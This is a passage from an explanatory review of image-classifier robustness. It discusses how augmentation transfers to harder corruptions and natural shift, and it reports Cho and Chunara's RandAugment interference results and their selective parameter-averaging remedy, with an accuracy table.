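A second experiment gives some evidence of transfer. Robey replaced the erasing program with a generative network that was supposed to learn erasing from examples, but it changed the pictures' colours and backgrounds instead. Training on these altered pictures raised accuracy on erased ones by about 5 points, though none of the altered pictures Robey shows has a patch missing.

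Networks transferred better from mild to severe versions of the same change. Robey trained networks on the two easiest levels of a traffic-sign dataset graded by difficulty, using a generative network to produce variations between those levels. At the hardest level, this gave nearly 10 points more accuracy than the other methods for haze and for shadow, and up to 15 points more for snow, but made almost no difference for rain.

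### Natural shift and interfering augmentations

Similarity may also help to explain why earlier studies of natural shift disagreed. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to artificial corruptions carries over only to real conditions that look like them. In the street scenes of Agnihotri and colleagues, agreement was closer for snow than for fog. This would fit if their simulated snow was more realistic than their simulated fog, though they did not test that explanation.

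More recent experiments have trained networks on one source of pictures and tested them on others. Cho and Chunara (2025) did this with RandAugment in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*. The table gives average accuracy on the new sources. VLCS consists of four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals taken by cameras in different places. In PACS and Office-Home, the networks trained on photographs, and the tests included drawings and other styles.

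| Training | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.39% | 53.90% | 76.87% | 20.55% |
| RandAugment | 49.45% | 50.01% | 72.44% | 23.21% |
| RandAugment with selective averaging | 58.38% | 59.46% | 78.17% | 26.12% |

RandAugment alone raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on two. On VLCS, which is closest to an ordinary change of source, accuracy fell on all three new collections. On Terra Incognita, the whole gain came from one camera location, where accuracy rose from 22.9% to 36.4%, while it fell by 2 to 3 points at the other two. The paper lists the location that improved as both the training source and a test location, probably by mistake, which makes the gain somewhat less certain.

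Cho and Chunara attribute RandAugment's weak results to alterations that interfere with one another. Training on one altered copy of an image may push many of the network's parameters in the opposite direction from training on another, partly undoing what the network learned from the first.

In one experiment, a network was trained on MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees and then on digits at another angle. When the two angles differed by 30 degrees, accuracy on the first set was still 92.1% after the second round of training. It fell to 62.4% when they differed by 50 degrees and to 25.2% when they differed by 90. The share of parameters that the two sets pushed in opposite directions rose from 26% when the angles were the same to 34% when they differed by 90 degrees. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the network saw the two rotations one after the other, while ordinary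 augmentation mixes different alterations throughout training.

Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, regularly compares the network with a copy saved some steps earlier. It finds the 80% of parameters that changed most and replaces each with the average of its old and new values. With this remedy, RandAugment went from doing worse than ordinary training on Office-Home and VLCS to doing better.

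The improvement does not prove that forgetting was the cause. Averaging a network's parameters over time often helps for other reasons, as it did in adversarial training. When Cho and Chunara averaged all the parameters instead of the 80% that had changed the most, accuracy was 57.01% on PACS and 59.23% on Office-Home, only slightly lower than with selective averaging. They did not report ordinary training with the same averaging, so it is unclear how much of the final gain depends on augmentation.
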